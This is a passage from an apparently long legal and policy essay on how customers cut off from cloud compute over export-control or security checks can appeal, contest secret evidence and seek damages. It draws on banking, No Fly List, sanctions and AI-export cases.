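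That is slow, but the result carries more weight than in the EU because an ombudsman's final decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. The ombudsman also asks the bank for its reasons and evidence, internal policies, the closure letter and notes of conversations with the customer. British customers therefore have a better chance than European social media users of getting a decision on the facts, although they may have to run a business without a bank account while they wait.

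### What Google Cloud and AWS offer

When Google Cloud suspends a project, it shuts down the work running there, removes access and emails the owner a link for filing a formal appeal. The owner has to explain how they use the project and what they have done to fix the problem. Google promises a reply within two business days in most cases, but ErikaB acknowledged in May 2026 that customers sometimes wait up to three weeks.

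The appeal process suits a customer whose account really was misused. Google asks what caused the issue, what the customer did to resolve it, whether the behaviour was intentional and whether someone had broken into the project. The X-ray company could not answer the first two questions, since it has done nothing wrong and has nothing to fix. Yet ErikaB warns that an incomplete appeal can cause significant delays. A customer in *Requesting Help*, a thread on Google's developer forum, found that the form allowed only 500 characters.

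Customers who file a second appeal to add information may lose their place in the queue. *Google Cloud project suspension appeal* describes a customer who had appealed three times and heard nothing after 19 days. When the customer tried to open a support ticket, they were sent back to the page about the restriction. *Default Gemini Project suspended* (2026) describes another customer's wait of more than three weeks for a decision that Google had promised within two business days. Both accounts come from the customers themselves.

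Google keeps a suspended project for nine months before marking it for deletion. Full deletion follows about 30 days later, although some stored files can disappear much sooner. The data should outlast even a slow appeal, but the customer can't use it while waiting.

AWS customers ask for reinstatement through a support case. In reply to the post *AWS account blocked account reinstatement case remains unassigned for over 48 hours*, an AWS employee said the support team generally takes cases in the order they arrive. The customer answered that they had already lost a client because of the suspension and that nobody had clearly explained the reason for it. Taking cases in order treats customers equally, but it means a company with an idle training run can wait behind someone with a forgotten password or an unpaid bill.

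Suspended customers may not be able to pay for faster support either. *AWS account still suspended 5 days after payment* describes a customer who tried to upgrade to a better support plan and found that the suspension blocked the purchase. *AWS Account Suspended Despite Completing Verification Before Suspension* reports that a customer lost access over identity checks after sending in all the documents. If the report is accurate, this mistake closely resembles those that know-your-customer checks for AI would produce. AWS's side of these cases isn't public.

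Google has a separate appeals team and AWS handles appeals through its support system, but in both cases the customer deals only with the company that suspended it and has no guaranteed date for an answer. Microsoft Azure and the neoclouds set their own terms, which may be better or worse. A large customer can negotiate. For a company about to rent 500 chips, a named contact who can lift a suspension could be worth more than a small discount.

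### A timetable for a halted training run

Suppose the neocloud suspends the X-ray company early on a Friday, which is day 1. The model needs another 20 days of training. The company has the chips until the end of day 30, when another customer takes them over. It appeals at once, and after a successful appeal it needs one day to get the chips working together again. The latest useful answer therefore comes at the end of:

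30 − 20 − 1 = day 9

Applying the waiting times from other fields to this run gives the following results:

| When the answer comes | Where the waiting time comes from | When training would end |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | A same-day phone call | Day 22 |
| Day 5 (Tuesday) | Google's two business days | Day 26 |
| Day 9 | The latest useful answer | Day 30 |
| Day 21 | The longer waits at Google | Day 42, but the chips go after day 30 |
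| Day 56 | A British bank's time limit for replying | The chips have gone |
| Day 65 | The average at Appeals Centre Europe | The chips have gone |
| Day 90 | The EU's normal limit for a settlement body | The chips have gone |
| About day 180 | The ombudsman's six-month mark | The chips have gone |

An answer on day 21 would give the company its account back with eight days left for training, enough time to finish less than half of the remaining work. A European settlement body or the British ombudsman would typically decide the case too late for a win to bring much more than an apology and perhaps some money.

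Interim relief changes this more than a faster decision would. If the neocloud let the company train at half speed during the appeal, the decision could come as late as day 20 and the model would still be ready on day 30. If the neocloud took away only 50 of the 500 chips, as in the November rule example, the 20 days of work would take a little over 22. Even with a day lost to rearranging the chips, the company would finish on day 24, even if the appeal were still undecided.

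Access to the half-trained model would help too. If the company could download it on day 1 and find chips elsewhere within a week, it would finish on day 28. But a second provider using the same screening data might flag the same shareholder, and the company would then have to appeal again.

A late decision can still help if the remedy includes time on the chips. After winning on day 21, the X-ray company would need 12 days beyond its original booking. The neocloud could give it those days on other chips or, if the next customer's contract allowed it, delay that customer.

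## Appeals when the reasons are secret

Even a quick appeal does little for a customer who doesn't know what to disprove. But when a compute check serves national security, the provider or the government may have good reason to withhold the evidence. It might come from an informant whom a detailed explanation would expose. It might also be something ordinary, such as a pattern in the customer's power use, which a real violator would disguise after learning about it.

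The invented provider flagged 118 customers, of whom 100 are innocent and 18 are violators. Explaining every flag would let the innocent customers answer, but it would also tell the violators something useful. If the provider keeps all its reasons secret, the violators learn nothing, but the innocent customers can't defend themselves. The provider can't explain only to the innocent, because the purpose of the appeal is to determine who they are.

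Secrecy is more useful before a cut-off than after one. A violator whose chips are still running may not know that anyone is watching, so even asking them a question could ruin the investigation. Once the chips stop, the violator knows that something is wrong, so secrecy can still protect an informant or a detection method but can hardly hide that the violator is under suspicion.

### What a bank may not tell its customer

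US law bars banks and their staff from telling the people involved in a transaction that the bank has filed a suspicious activity report about it. The ban covers any information that would reveal that a report exists, and anyone who wilfully breaks it can face up to five years in prison. Congress has also exempted the reports from freedom of information requests and protected banks from lawsuits over filing them.

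The café owner in Ohio, whose daily deposits of $9,500 looked like structuring, therefore can't obtain the report or correct it. This may not harm her while her account stays open, but if the bank closes it, she has to guess why. The facts behind a report aren't secret, so the bank could lawfully ask about her deposits, and she could send her insurance policy. But a clerk faces no risk from saying too little and could be prosecuted for saying too much.

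British banks are under a similar ban. In 2006 and 2007 HSBC delayed four transfers for Jayesh Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, while it reported its suspicions and waited for official permission to pay. It would not tell him why. Shah said that the Zimbabwean authorities heard about the delays and seized his investments, and he sued the bank for more than $300 million. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that HSBC would have to prove at trial that its staff had really suspected him. In 2012 the High Court accepted that they had, and Shah lost, though the bank never had to show that he had laundered any money.

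If a compute scheme copied this ban, it would need to state what a provider may still say. A neocloud that had reported the X-ray company could then ask for the fund's registration papers without fear of breaking the ban, as long as it didn't mention the report.

### Two cases about the No Fly List

In January 2005 Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, tried to board a flight in San Francisco, and police arrested her because she was on the US government's No Fly List. An FBI agent had put her there by accident. He was supposed to mark on a form the databases that she should *not* be added to, but he filled it in the wrong way round. When she asked the government to correct its records, it replied without saying whether she was on any list. It also revoked her visa, so she could not attend her trial.

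The agent discovered his mistake in September 2013, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him. In January 2014 a federal judge in San Francisco held that the government had denied her due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, and ordered it to correct every record containing the error. The government conceded that she was not a threat, but the ruling did not restore her visa. The error could be found by showing the agent his own form, without showing Ibrahim any intelligence.

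In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen US citizens and permanent residents who could not board flights challenged the government's redress procedure. Each had applied to the redress programme and received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the no-fly list. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this gave them no meaningful way to contest a listing. The government had to tell them whether they were on the list and give unclassified reasons detailed enough for them to answer, though it could withhold some information case by case.

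That October the government told seven of the thirteen that they were not on the list. It didn't say whether it had ever had good grounds to suspect them, so it may not have been wrong about all seven. It then changed the programme so that US citizens and residents could learn their status, receive an unclassified summary where possible, and respond. A federal appeals court upheld the new procedure in 2019, although the government had still withheld some of its reasons from the people who sued.

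### What courts have required for companies and frozen assets

*Ralls v. CFIUS* is a closer analogy for compute checks because it concerned ownership. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government should first have told Ralls about the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but that Ralls had no right to the classified evidence. The two sides settled in 2015, and Ralls sold the wind farms.

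American courts applied the same principle twice in August 2026. One case concerned Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the government had labelled a "Chinese military company". The other concerned Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It justified the designation in a four-page memo, largely on the grounds that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation.

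The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic has no access to its models once the department has deployed them. The company's designation as a security risk rested on a misunderstanding that it "could have readily dispelled", but it saw the factual basis only after it sued. The court held that, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must notify an organisation before labelling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified material, and let it answer in writing. The government produced no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from doing this, and it put its entire record on the court's public docket.

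The law is not settled. In September 2026, the appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to a parallel designation under a different statute, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The California court also accepted that some foreign organisations have no due process rights, so a start-up in Singapore with few ties to the United States might be unable to rely on any of these rulings.

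European courts went further for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations listed in October 2001 as a suspected supporter of terrorism. The EU froze his assets without telling him why. In 2008 its highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he could neither defend himself nor get effective court review. The EU sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons and froze his assets again. The UN removed him from its list in 2012, and in 2013 the EU court confirmed that the second freeze was unlawful.

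The 2013 judgment explains how a court should handle secret evidence. For the decision to stand, at least one of the stated reasons must be specific and supported by evidence. The authority can show the judges material that it withholds from the person. The judges then decide whether the secrecy is justified, whether the person could be given a summary instead, and how much weight to give evidence that the person couldn't answer. If the authority won't show the judges its evidence, they must decide without it. The EU lost because it produced no evidence for the allegations against Kadi. The judgment is a better model for what an appeal should examine than for how long it should take, because Kadi had waited 11 years to get off the UN list.

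### Getting off the Entity List

A company on the US Entity List can ask the End-User Review Committee to remove it. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add a company, but removal needs a unanimous vote, so a single department can block it.

To add a company, the committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company is or might become involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests. The published notice often gives the reason in a sentence or two, so a company seeking removal has to guess at the rest and offer information that might change the committee's mind. The members should vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, but they can agree to postpone. If the committee refuses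 to remove the company, the company cannot use the ordinary export appeals procedure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to publish how many companies apply for removal from its list or succeed, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. Removal can be fairly quick. BIS removed Sandvine, a Canadian network company, in October 2024, about eight months after listing it for helping governments censor the internet. Sandvine had reformed its business and agreed to leave dozens of countries. BIS removed China's Institute of Forensic Science in 2023, when the United States wanted Chinese help against fentanyl. Neither removal was a finding that BIS had made a mistake.

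The X-ray company couldn't use this process at all, because neither it nor its shareholder is on the list.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released its model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could access Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

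The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" notice, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. The government does not publish these notices, and it had released neither the order nor its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* appeared. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported the stated reason from a copy of the letter. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which notes that the letter did not explain what military intelligence agencies might do with the models.

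In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic thought the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, described the same jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts and notes that Amazon, the reported source of the tip, invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Outsiders could not easily judge between the two accounts because no technical finding had been published.

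The order also had fewer internal checks than an Entity List decision. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed it and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

Anthropic could have applied for a licence or sued, but neither was a quick way to answer the accusation. The ordinary export appeal, if it applied, would have gone to Kessler, whose boss had signed the letter. The company negotiated instead, with its technical staff meeting officials almost every day, and on 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted the phrases "diversion risks" and "significant progress" from the letter restoring access, but the public still learned very little from them.

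Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. The dispute took 19 days, far less time than the court cases, but few companies can get daily meetings with the department that restricted them.

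Customers were in an even weaker position. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, employed Canadian developers and relied on Anthropic's models. It sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not a party. The models became available again eight days after Legion filed. Export law limits what courts can review, but the order's novelty gave Legion grounds for a challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented, and the order also departed from BIS's earlier position on cloud access.

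Legion was in much the same position as a compute customer whose provider receives a secret order. Nobody had accused Legion of anything, and it had no evidence of its own to show the order was unnecessary. Only Anthropic or the government could explain how dangerous the jailbreak was.

In this case both the standard and the evidence were unclear. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street Institute, criticised the use of export law without published criteria. In August the government reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for releasing advanced models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Hiding a rule from companies that are trying to follow it is much harder to justify than hiding an informant's name from a violator.

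### Four ways to handle secret evidence

An unclassified summary gives the customer the accusation without the source. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements and contacts, must be told enough of the case against them to give their lawyers useful instructions. The security objection is that even a summary can expose a source. If only three people knew about a payment, mentioning it suggests that one of them was the source. But many accusations about compute can be stated without revealing the source. The X-ray company could answer a claim about its shareholder without knowing who made it.

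Workload flags are harder to summarise safely, because a violator who learns which signal exposed it can change that signal. The provider could state its conclusion without revealing its method. If it told the university that it suspected a large AI training run between 3 and 9 May, the university could send its climate program in response without learning whether the provider had looked at power, network traffic or temperature.

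A security-cleared advocate is a lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues against it on the customer's behalf. Britain has used such lawyers, called special advocates, since the late 1990s. Once they have seen the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent without permission. Governments worry that every extra reader could leak the evidence and that an advocate's questions could accidentally reveal some of it. Vetting and the ban on contact reduce those risks, but the ban also makes the advocate less useful, because an advocate who can't ask the X-ray company about its shareholder might never hear about the document that clears the company.

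The US Treasury had frozen the assets of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, and designated it a supporter of terrorism. In 2012 a US appeals court held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary of the evidence or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see it. But the court also held that this error had made no difference to the outcome, and it let the designation stand.

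A judge who sees the whole file can notice without the customer's help that the evidence is missing or concerns someone else. Officials object that judges lack the expertise to assess intelligence and that foreign agencies may stop sharing it if courts can read it. Judges can defer to officials on how dangerous a weapon is and still check whether two companies have the same registration number. The greater weakness is that the judge hears only one side and might accept a plausible mistake. Secret files can also matter less than officials suggest. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held its first secret hearing, in a case about sanctions on Iran's Bank Mellat, and concluded that the secret material had made no difference.

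Secrecy could also expire unless the government renews it. This has been tried with a compute provider, though for searches of customers' data rather than cut-offs. Microsoft sued the US government in 2016 because courts kept forbidding it to tell customers that investigators had demanded their data. It had received 2,576 such orders in 18 months, 1,752 of them with no end date. In 2017 the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit most orders to a year, and Microsoft dropped the case.

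A deadline for ending secrecy could expose informants who stay in danger for decades, and a patient violator could wait it out. In those cases, the government could ask a judge for more time, but it would have to explain why the danger continues. For a halted training run, though, a year of secrecy would be far too long. In the earlier timetable, the X-ray company needed its account back by the end of day 9. If secrecy lapsed after seven days, the company would have two days left to answer and get a decision.

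### When a private provider makes the decision

A private provider can't give a customer or anyone else evidence it has never seen, so which remedies work depends on whether the provider relied on its own check or on a government instruction.

| Remedy | The provider relied on its own check | The provider followed a secret government instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | The provider can write one from its own records | The agency has to write it |
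| Cleared advocate | A lawyer who signs a confidentiality agreement is usually enough | The government has to clear the lawyer and open its file |
| Judge who sees the file | A court or an agreed arbitrator can examine the provider's records | The agency has to give the judge its evidence |
| Time limit on secrecy | The contract can set one | A law or court order has to set one |

When a cut-off results from a provider's own checks, a summary of the reasons is the easiest remedy and probably the most useful. The provider's secrets are mostly commercial, such as its software settings, and it can usually tell the customer which shareholder raised the concern without revealing them. If the customer disputed the settings, an outside reviewer could examine them confidentially. A large cloud company may already have staff with security clearances for its government work, but a small neocloud may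 have none. Clearances also wouldn't help with evidence that an agency refuses to share.

When a government agency instructs a provider to cut off a customer, the provider should at least be free to name the agency, so that the customer doesn't waste a week appealing to the wrong organisation. Sometimes even that might expose an investigation. The customer then can't ask for a review of an instruction it doesn't know about, so a security-cleared official outside the agency could review every such instruction automatically, within a few days.

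Providers might also claim secrecy when they have no secret to protect, much as some of Bank of America's agents blamed the state for the bank's own freezes. A regulator could prevent this by letting a provider withhold reasons on security grounds only if it has a written government instruction with a reference number that the outside reviewer can check. In the X-ray case, the neocloud would have no such instruction, so it would have to tell the company which two names its software had matched.

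## Who is legally answerable for a wrongful cut-off

Suppose the neocloud admits that it confused two funds and reopens the X-ray company's account, but only on day 21. The company can't finish its model before its booking ends, and it loses a $2 million hospital contract. It might sue the neocloud, the firm that supplied the screening data, or the government whose rule the neocloud was trying to follow. No court appears to have decided such a case about AI chips. The nearest precedents involve a social network, nursing homes and a parcel carrier.

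### What the contract allows

Cloud contracts usually favour the provider. The AWS customer agreement, updated in June (AWS, 2026), lets the company suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use could be fraudulent, threatens security or could expose AWS to liability. AWS can also end the contract for no reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities", so an official might be able to have a customer cut off without issuing an order.

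The X-ray company's best argument would be that a provider that never compared the two funds' registration numbers did not make its determination "reasonably". But the provider only has to show that the customer *could* expose it to liability. It would reply that having a 30% shareholder with almost the same name as a blacklisted firm met that test until someone checked.

Customers with hijacked accounts are worse off. The AWS agreement makes them responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. If someone steals a company's password and uses its account to train a prohibited model, the company itself could therefore be in breach.

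Even if the X-ray company proved that the suspension broke the contract, it might recover very little. Suppose the neocloud copied AWS's terms and charges $2.50 an hour for each chip, or $30,000 a day for 500. The company had paid for ten days when the neocloud suspended it, and it then rented replacement chips elsewhere at $3 an hour for the remaining 20 days of training:

extra cost of replacement chips: $0.50 × 500 × 24 × 20 = $120,000

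most the neocloud could owe: 10 × $30,000 = $300,000

The $300,000 limit comes from a clause that caps liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a new customer has the least protection. The agreement also excludes claims for lost profits, so the company can't recover what it lost on the hospital contract. It excludes claims for the service being unavailable too, which might rule out recovering the $120,000. The neocloud could also bill the company for chips the company had reserved but couldn't use, though AWS says it may choose not to charge for a period of suspension.

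Courts in many places won't enforce such limits on liability in cases of deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, and AWS's cap doesn't apply where the law forbids it. A careless name match may not be serious enough to count as either. An internal memo showing that the provider knew its software would cut off innocent customers, like the presentation at Bank of America, would help the customer's case a good deal.

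Google's and Microsoft's standard terms have in recent years given customers slightly more protection against suspension. Google has generally given customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage policy, and has promised to explain an immediate suspension on request unless the law forbids it. Microsoft has limited suspensions to the smallest necessary part of the service. Both offer little more compensation, since they exclude lost profits and usually cap liability at about a year's fees.

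These terms can also change quickly. AWS can revise its agreement by posting a new version on its website. In November 2026, Morrison Foerster advised cloud companies to check how the new export rule affects their contracts.

### Parler's attempt to get back online

Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, asked a court to make Amazon restore its hosting. Amazon had cut it off on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol. The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler* reports that Amazon called the cut-off a "last resort" after Parler failed to remove posts calling for the rape, torture and assassination of politicians and others.

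Parler argued that Amazon had broken the contract by not giving it 30 days to fix the problem. But a separate clause allowed Amazon to act at once, and the judge relied on that clause. Parler also hurt its case by not denying its own breach. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Amazon had complained several times and that Parler accepted that users had posted material that broke Amazon's policies. Parler also claimed that Amazon had conspired to restrain trade and had interfered with its business.

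The judge refused to order Amazon to restore service to Parler. She did not dismiss the underlying claims, but thought Parler had fallen "far short" of raising serious questions about them (Justia, *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc*, 2021). Parler found another host and returned in mid-February, after about five weeks offline.

The X-ray company would have a stronger case because it broke no rule, and a judge would have no violent posts to weigh against it. But it could still win too late. The Parler ruling came ten days after the cut-off, which is quick for a court. At that pace, the X-ray company would win on day 11, and it needed its account back by the end of day 9.

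Courts could help customers more if providers gave notice before cutting them off. When the High Court helped Dahabshiil, the money transfer company, Barclays had announced the closure but not yet carried it out, so the judge could preserve a service that was still running. If a neocloud suspends an account overnight, the customer has to ask a judge to order the service restarted.

### Claims over discrimination and bad data

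A customer may have a claim outside the contract if the provider dropped it because of its owners' ancestry. An American civil rights law from 1866, now known as Section 1981, gives people the same right to make contracts regardless of race, and the Supreme Court has read "race" to include ancestry. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a television company with a Black owner sued under this law after a cable operator declined to carry its channels. The Court held that a plaintiff must show it would have got the contract if not for race.

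That is hard to show for an export check. A neocloud that dropped the London design studio whose co-founder had moved to Chengdu could say it was worried about where she lived, not about her being Chinese. The argument might fail if the neocloud kept a studio whose British co-founder had also moved there.

The X-ray company would have a weaker claim against the screening firm than Finsbury Park Mosque had over its World-Check entry, which was misleading about the mosque itself. The screening firm said nothing false, because its list described the blacklisted subsidiary correctly and the neocloud matched it to the wrong fund. Even if the firm had supplied the match, an American company couldn't use the credit reporting law under which Sergio Ramirez sued TransUnion, because that law protects only individuals.

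### When a private decision counts as the government's

The US Constitution requires only the government to follow fair procedures. A neocloud that closes an account without hearing the customer's side doesn't violate the Constitution unless a court treats the closure as the government's own act, which lawyers call state action.

The leading case is *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982). Doctors at nursing homes in New York had decided that some patients needed less care and should move elsewhere, and the patients complained they had not had a fair hearing. The state regulated the homes closely, paid the medical bills of more than 90% of their patients, and could penalise a home for keeping people who did not need to be there. The Supreme Court still found no state action, because the doctors had made the medical judgements. The government is responsible for a private decision only if it forced the decision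 or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's own.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association said that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had used pressure rather than regulation to get insurers and banks to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. She had allegedly hinted to Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cut its ties with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The claim was against Vullo, not the insurers, and an appeals court held in 2025 that she was immune from it because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

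Applied to compute, these cases suggest different results depending on why the provider checked the customer:

| Why the provider acted | Whose decision a US court would probably say it was | Whom the customer could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Its own terms, or a chip seller's condition | The provider's, unless an official threatened it | The provider, under the contract |
| A legal duty to check customers and refuse some of them | Probably still the provider's | The provider, though it will blame the rule |
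| An order to cut off a named customer | The government's | The government |

The middle row is the least certain. As in *Blum*, the government writes a rule and punishes firms for keeping the wrong people, but the firm decides who those people are. The X-ray company could reply that the doctors in *Blum* used medical judgement, whereas the November export rule leaves a provider very little choice once it has decided where a customer's parent company is. It could also cite *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, including tests that federal rules allowed but did not require. *Skinner* would help the company challenge the check, but the harm came from what the neocloud did with the result.

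*Vullo* would help the X-ray company if a Commerce Department official had privately pressured the neocloud to drop it. But that case was about speech, and the neocloud didn't cut the company off for its opinions, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to unfair procedure.

### Suing the government over export controls

Customers also have difficulty challenging a government decision. People normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence, but the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything done under the Export Control Reform Act from that review. It also exempts export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public before making a rule.

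The remaining claim is that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, made this claim after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in July 2020 for using forced labour. Esquel denied the accusation and, according to *Contrary to National Security*, complained that it had received no notice before the listing.

In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) explained why the appeals court would not suspend the listing. To win, a company must show that the agency plainly broke a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Esquel argued that the department could list companies only for the reasons in one part of the Act, which included weapons and terrorism but not human rights. The court found that another part, allowing any other action "necessary to carry out" the Act, was broad enough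 to cover human rights. It also doubted that an agency's failure to follow its own regulations could ever count as acting beyond its powers.

The ruling is especially bad for victims of mistaken identity, because this kind of review does not cover "an erroneous assessment of the particular facts". If the Commerce Department itself had listed the X-ray company after confusing two funds, the mistake would be factual, and the claim would probably fail however obvious the mistake was. Katsas compared such lawsuits to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game, and the Supreme Court repeated the comparison in 2025.

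A constitutional claim is more promising for an American company. Esquel made one, but the appeals court did not decide it. The Ralls case, about wind farms, suggests that a company could at least demand the unclassified evidence, though a foreign company may have no such right. A company that won would rarely receive money, because *ultra vires* claims lead only to court orders, and the law that allows negligence suits against the US government excludes claims for interfering with a contract.

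Donohue (2026) finds that a growing number of national security measures fall under the Administrative Procedure Act and that judges defer to the government less than they used to. *Out of Control* is more pessimistic and calls domestic challenges to one set of export rules "relative long shots". Both can be right, because a change in judges' attitudes does not remove an exemption that Congress wrote into the Export Control Reform Act.

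Congress has treated a similar list differently. In 2024 it amended the law behind the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to an August opinion from the D.C. Circuit (2026). The Pentagon must now give its justification for each company on the unclassified part of the list, and the law provides for court review even when a listing relies on classified information. So national security does not have to rule out ordinary review.

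None of this helps the X-ray company as things stand, because the Commerce Department made no decision about it.

### European rights for people and for businesses

If the X-ray company were in Denmark, it might hope for more from European data law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person has explicitly agreed. When the decision is based on a contract or the person's agreement, that person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

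Two rulings by the EU's highest court have strengthened the article. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German bank had refused a woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency said the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. A screening firm that sends a neocloud a risk score for a person could be responsible in the same way, even if a neocloud employee cuts off the person's access.

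In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check indicated that she might not be able to pay. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the software had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the firm claimed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see. A flagged compute customer needs much the same protection.

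But the GDPR protects people, not companies, so neither the X-ray company nor the fund can use Article 22. If the software had confused one of the company's directors with a blacklisted man, the director could demand that the neocloud correct its records about him and perhaps claim compensation. It is less clear whether he could contest the suspension of his company's account. A researcher renting chips in her own name would have a much better claim.

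In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Providers would find it easier to justify automatic checks, but customers would keep the right to ask for human review.

Businesses have some rights under the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. A cloud provider can't require more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. After the notice period, the provider must normally help the customer move within 30 days, and the customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. These rules are designed for customers that choose to leave. They don't give a customer the right to stay, or to keep using the chips during a dispute.

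The Act's rules on unfair contract terms could be more useful. They cover terms about data that one business imposes on another without negotiating. A term is presumed unfair if it prevents the customer from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends, or lets the business that imposed it end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. AWS normally promises customers 30 days to retrieve their files after a contract ends, but not when it terminates for cause or at a government's request. In Europe, the X-ray company could challenge a clause like that and try to recover its half-trained model.

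The neocloud would reply that a suspected export violation is a serious ground. It might also argue that a chip rental contract is not an agreement about data, or that it had only suspended the account without ending the contract. The November 2025 proposal would relax the switching rules for many custom-built services under older contracts. For now, the company has a decent chance of recovering its files under the Data Act, but very little chance of regaining access to the chips.

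### Legal protection for reporting a customer

Since 1992, US law has protected banks from lawsuits, including contract claims, for reporting suspicious activity to the authorities or for not telling the customer about the report. Courts disagree about whether the bank must have suspected the customer in good faith. A federal appeals court in Atlanta held in 1997 that it must, but one in New York held in 1999 that the law contains no such condition.

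The protection covers the bank's report but not its closure of the account. The café owner in Ohio can't sue her bank for telling the Treasury about her deposits, but she could still sue if it broke her contract by keeping her money. Under a newer law, the government can't penalise a bank for keeping a suspect's account open if investigators asked it to in writing.

Compute rules have not followed this arrangement. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for customer checks relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives much broader protection. Nobody is liable for what they do in good faith under that Act, and this could include closing an account. A neocloud that cut off the X-ray company after an honest mistake under the proposed rules might not have been liable even for breach of contract.

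The November rule relies on the Export Control Reform Act instead, which appears to have no such general protection. A provider can still argue that the law prevented it from performing the contract. That defence works if the law really did bar it from serving the customer, but a provider that misread the shareholder register has broken the contract unless the contract allowed the suspension. So the X-ray company would keep its claim, and the neocloud would depend on the contract to limit it.

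Shielding providers from liability for reporting a customer gives them less reason to cut it off, especially if they also have permission to keep serving it while officials investigate. But a shield that covers cut-offs removes one of the few consequences providers face for cutting off a customer by mistake.

### Microsoft and two sanctioned customers

Microsoft faced this problem twice in 2025. Both cases show how a government's sanctions can affect a customer through its cloud provider, though neither involved AI chips or a mistaken match.

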